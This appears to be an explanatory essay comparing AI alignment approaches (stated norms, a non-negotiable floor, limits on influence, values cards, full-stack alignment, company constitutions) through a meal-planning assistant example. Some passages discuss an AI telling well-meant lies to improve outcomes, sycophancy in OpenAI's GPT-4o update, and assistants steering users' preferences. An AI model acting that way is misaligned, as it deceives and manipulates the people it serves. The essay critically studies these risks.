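Rodemann and colleagues prefer to start from rules that people state in advance, because people agree on sensible rules more reliably than they follow them. Most people accept, for instance, that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, yet their choices often break this rule. In one method, the assistant asks about some pairs and uses the rule to fill in the others. This guarantees a consistent ranking, but the ranking may not be the person's own. Suppose the meal planner's user would choose ribs over noodles, noodles over soup, and soup over ribs. If the assistant asks about only two of these pairs, it will miss the inconsistency, and its ranking will depend on which two it chooses. It will rank ribs first if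 it asks about the first two pairs, and noodles first if it asks about the last two.

They also report a comparison of two methods for choosing each next word when GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, generates text. The comparison uses two automatic scores. MAUVE measures how closely the text resembles human writing. QText measures how well the text follows from the prompt and how little it repeats itself, two qualities that researchers fixed in advance.

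| Measure | Contrastive search | DoubleExp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resemblance to human writing (MAUVE) | 82.8 | 87.2 |
| Fit with the prompt and variety (QText) | 89.7 | 82.2 |
| Human judges who found it more coherent | 66% | 34% |

The judges' preferences matched the qualities fixed in advance. They also found contrastive search more fluent, though the paper's overall figure of 59% must be a mistake or come from different data, since it is lower than the figure for each of the three text collections. So copying what people write can produce worse text than aiming for qualities readers value. But the researchers established this by asking people which text was better, so their experiment is evidence against imitating behaviour and gives little reason to reject stated preferences.

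### Norms for the assistant's role

If developers start from stated standards, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would take those standards from the role the AI plays. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road even if its passenger is in a hurry, and a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume that what someone wants in one setting carries over to another. When two options are hard to compare, it helps the person understand them without pretending to know which is better. It may put the person's values ahead of a momentary request, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. It also considers other people, so it might try to talk an angry user out of hurting someone, and could refuse to help.

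The meal assistant would still learn its user's scores, but high scores would no longer prove that it was doing its job well. Much like a good private cook, it might ask what she likes about the ribs, mention the salt, and offer to add other dishes. If she still wanted ribs, it would serve them.

To train such an assistant, developers would collect people's judgments of how an ideal assistant behaves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think RLHF already works roughly like this, since raters mostly judge replies by standards such as helpfulness. Developers could also give some raters more say than others. When judging whether a reply does harm, they could give more weight to the people it would harm, or follow whoever objects most strongly.

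An AI could be aligned to norms negotiated by everyone with a stake in it. People can agree on a few rules for an assistant without agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome, so the negotiation could be manageable. If they can't agree and the AI affects hardly anyone except its user, different people can have assistants that follow different rules. For cases that no actual agreement covers, developers could work out what the parties would have agreed to.

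Kazeev and Phan object that people with distorted values would write those values into the norms. In a town where wives obey their husbands, for example, residents might agree that an assistant should check with the husband before it books anything for a wife. The custom would then gain the authority of a negotiated agreement.

The conditions that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues place on a fair agreement partly address this. The more demanding version, which follows the philosophers John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, requires norms to have a justification that no one affected could reasonably reject. A wife could reasonably reject a rule that makes her bookings depend on her husband's consent, but she may not actually reject it if she has learned to think it proper. Someone else therefore has to judge what she could reasonably reject. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that fair agreement also requires social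 and political institutions that technical work can't supply.

### A floor that nobody can negotiate away

Kazeev and Phan would make a few standards non-negotiable. The AI's objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how it may do so. Refusing a request always keeps an AI within these limits, but it leaves the problem unsolved, so they treat refusal as a last resort.

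They want evaluators to test each part of this floor without asking whether people approve of the answers:

- For competence, evaluators choose a result in advance, such as whether a patient recovers.
- For accuracy, they check the AI's forecasts, including whether events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.
- For honesty, they reword questions to invite a different answer, and check whether the AI's stated confidence still matches its internal probabilities.
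- For lawfulness, they check mainly that the AI won't help with things like bribery or fabricated evidence.

Developers would first train the AI to meet the minimum standards, using real outcomes and checks on the steps of its reasoning. They would then adapt it to different cultures within those standards, and publish each version of the standards so that the people affected could challenge them.

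The limits can conflict with what users or governments want. An assistant may write a persuasive sales pitch, for example, but not invent a customer's testimonial. If a law requires it to leave something out, as the European right to be forgotten does, it should omit as little as the law allows and disclose the omission where it legally can. If a law requires it to say something false, it should decline to discuss the subject if the law permits silence.

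The floor changes the meal case less than one might expect, because the user's own goal determines what counts as competence. If she asks for dinners she will enjoy, the assistant can serve ribs every night, as long as it doesn't claim that the glaze is low in sugar. If she asks for help with her blood pressure, evaluators should judge the assistant by her blood pressure, even if she rates every dinner a four.

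Critics can say that the floor is a set of Western values presented as universal. Kazeev and Phan grant that they write from within a tradition, but reply that each standard is measured by something other than popular opinion: accuracy by the facts, competence by results, honesty by what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether officials apply rules predictably. If most people in a country came to believe vaccines were dangerous, the accurate answer about vaccines would stay the same.

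That is convincing for accuracy but less so for lawfulness. Researchers can measure how predictably officials apply rules, but the measurement doesn't show how much predictability matters compared with, say, loyalty to one's family.

The reply also shows how little the floor excludes. The floor stops an assistant from helping to bribe an official, even where bribery is normal, but Kazeev and Phan also want to stop AI from endorsing practices such as hitting children. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary. Hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, so the case against it has to rest on evidence about outcomes.

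Gender roles are harder to exclude. Kazeev and Phan include them among the values that have no external benchmark, and they say an AI should adapt to people's values where no benchmark favours either side and the floor isn't at stake. An assistant following that rule could arrange a wife's days around her husband's wishes, as a preference-matching assistant would.

Another worry is that rewarding an AI for results will teach it to tell well-meant lies. Kazeev and Phan respond by making honesty a constraint on what the AI may do instead of one more item in its score. Suppose the meal planner would gain three points for improving its user's health with a lie and lose two for dishonesty. If it only added up the points, it would lie. With honesty as a constraint, it could not lie to her however much her health would improve.

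The assistant could still choose what to emphasise and when to bring it up, as an honest doctor does. These choices would give the assistant considerable influence over what she comes to prefer.

### Limits on how an AI may change people

Kanwal and Tran would regulate that influence directly. In their model, the AI helps change a person's preferences and beliefs. It tries to raise her estimated well-being over the whole period, but it may use only policies that meet five conditions.

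| Condition | What it requires | In the meal case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inner coherence | Little conflict between cravings, goals and values | The menu doesn't set her cravings against her plans for her health |
| Reflective endorsement | Little regret at the end | Years later, she isn't sorry about the dinners |
| Bounded influence | No large or sudden shift away from a baseline | A month of menus doesn't put her off all other food |
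| Epistemic integrity | No growth in the factual errors behind her preferences | Her beliefs about salt don't get worse |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | More options kept open when her wishes are unclear | She goes on trying new dishes and learning to cook them |

Bounded influence shows why these conditions are hard to apply. The formal version compares the preferences θ that a person would have at each time t under the AI's policy π with those she would have under a baseline policy π₀:

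Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]), with Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

The distance d measures how far apart the two sets of preferences are, δ limits the gap at any one time, and B limits the total.

Suppose the user chooses plain food 20% of the time and would go on doing so without an assistant. An assistant teaches her to cook lentils well, and over four weeks the share rises to 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%. The gaps from the baseline are 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, or 50 in total. If the limit B is 40, the assistant has exceeded it. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor, so suppose the baseline is a good dietitian who would have achieved the same rise. The assistant's total is then zero, but an assistant that left her tastes alone would now total 50 and exceed the limit.

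Kanwal and Tran admit that their conditions for good development rest on normative choices, and that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when someone's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. They respond that systems which shape people's choices are never neutral, so designers should state their assumptions where others can examine them. This is a good reason to write the choices down, but it doesn't settle who should make them when the user, her doctor and the company disagree.

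Developers also couldn't train an assistant this way yet, because they would need to forecast how months of interaction change a person's preferences, which they can't observe directly. Kanwal and Tran would reserve the strictest requirements for systems with a lot of influence. An assistant that plans all of someone's dinners would have to meet them, but a website she searches for a recipe twice a year would not.

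### The values behind preferences

A person's behaviour may not show what matters to her about it. A note on alignment by Meaning Labs gives the example of an AI that watches someone make coffee. If the AI is given coffee as a goal, it might make as much as possible, as fast as possible. But the person may enjoy smelling the beans and packing the pot, or be looking forward to the company that comes later.

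*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* proposes asking people directly about their values. It follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that aren't merely instrumental. When someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, her wish for somewhere intimate enough to talk is a value, but her need for a place that is open is only instrumental.

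Moral graph elicitation starts with a request to an AI, such as a parent asking how to handle disobedient children. A chatbot interviews each participant about what the AI should consider in replying, and turns the answer into a short description called a values card. When the request came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, some participants wanted the AI to help her make her own choice, while others wanted it to help her find people with more life experience. Participants then compare pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that situation. Each judgment links the less wise card to the wiser one, and these links form the moral graph.

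The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled these people experts.

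The percentages measure whether people accepted the process, which matters for public trust in an AI built on it, but they don't show that the winning values were wise. The researchers left training a model to later work, so the trial also can't show whether one would give better advice. People's surroundings can still shape which values they judge wiser. In the town where wives obey, for example, participants might vote obedience the wisest value.

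The result about experience is a partial reply. If people tend to recognise the judgment of those who have faced a decision, a woman who left her husband and lived well might persuade her neighbours, but only if she took part and they didn't dismiss her for having left.

In the meal case, the interview might reveal that the user loves ribs because they remind her of Sunday lunches with her family. The assistant could then save them for Sundays and try other dishes during the week. But she may simply like the taste. By Taylor's definition a taste is not a value, so the values card would leave it out, and an assistant that followed only the card would ignore one of the main reasons people choose their dinner.

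*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach from AI systems to the institutions around them. It argues that information about what people value gets lost as it passes from one institution to the next. A user wants meaningful connection, the recommender system records engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. An assistant owned by a supermarket chain could understand its user's values perfectly and still recommend whatever earned the chain the most. The paper therefore proposes aligning companies, markets and regulators with what people value at the same time as the AI. This comes closer to dealing with the shop that sold mostly sweets than better estimates of her taste would.

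Edelman and colleagues propose aligning AI using what they call thick models of value, which represent why people care about something and distinguish values such as love and responsibility from tastes, fads and addictions. An assistant with such a model might learn that a user who asks about her health wants energy and enjoyment more than the longest possible life. Edelman and colleagues don't think correcting preferences could replace these models, because someone would still have to decide what counts as full information or as an addicted choice, and that can't be determined from a ranking of options.

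Kanwal and Tran complain that full-stack alignment describes what a coherent system should look like without giving developers a way to train one. Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical, but reply that early examples show the approach can work. They say that turning these examples into reliable methods will require a coordinated research programme.

### How far practice has left preference matching

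AI companies already write down standards that their models should meet whether or not users ask for them. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic warns that technology can easily serve people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones. It wants Claude to avoid encouraging reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, in which case relying on Claude for it is fine. If a user wants emotional support, Claude should provide it while also caring whether she has other people to turn to.

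OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, contains a rule against sycophancy. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to it, asking its models to support users' relationships with other people and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional dependence.

These documents set a goal other than giving users whatever they would rate most highly. They resemble the role-based norms of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, except that the companies wrote them and most of the people they affect had no part in negotiating them. Preferences still matter in Anthropic's test for reliance, since what a person would endorse on reflection is a kind of informed preference. Under either document, the meal assistant could mention salt, but it would have little reason to refuse an adult her ribs.

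Edelman and colleagues class such documents as "values-as-text", because they leave a language model to interpret words without an account of what values are or how they fit together. In their view, companies then have to keep patching vague principles that fail in new situations. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* adds that several principles may apply to one reply, without a rule for which comes first. When Anthropic let members of the public vote on principles in 2023, the popular ones included "The AI should be fun". This criticism applies more to the short lists of that period than to Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which is many pages long and explains its reasons and priorities.

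A model still has to be trained to follow a written standard, and that training can rely on the older preference-based methods. In Anthropic's original constitutional method, written principles replace the human rater's taste, but the training rewards whichever reply the judge, a language model, prefers. For reasoning problems, some developers use fixed rules instead. Rodemann and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers rewarded it this way. Such rules don't exist for matters of taste, such as what makes a good dinner.

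User approval can also enter training more directly, as thumbs-up ratings did in OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. OpenAI didn't say how much those ratings counted, so outsiders can't tell how much weight approval has relative to the written rules.

Companies also need customers. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that people will drop an assistant that scolds them for one that doesn't, so they settle for a standard of honesty that is higher than the surrounding society's but not absolute. The company behind the meal assistant could write a good rule about its users' long-term health, test two versions that both comply with it, and keep the one that fewer people cancel. If that version serves more ribs, the menu will still depend on users' tastes, despite the rule.
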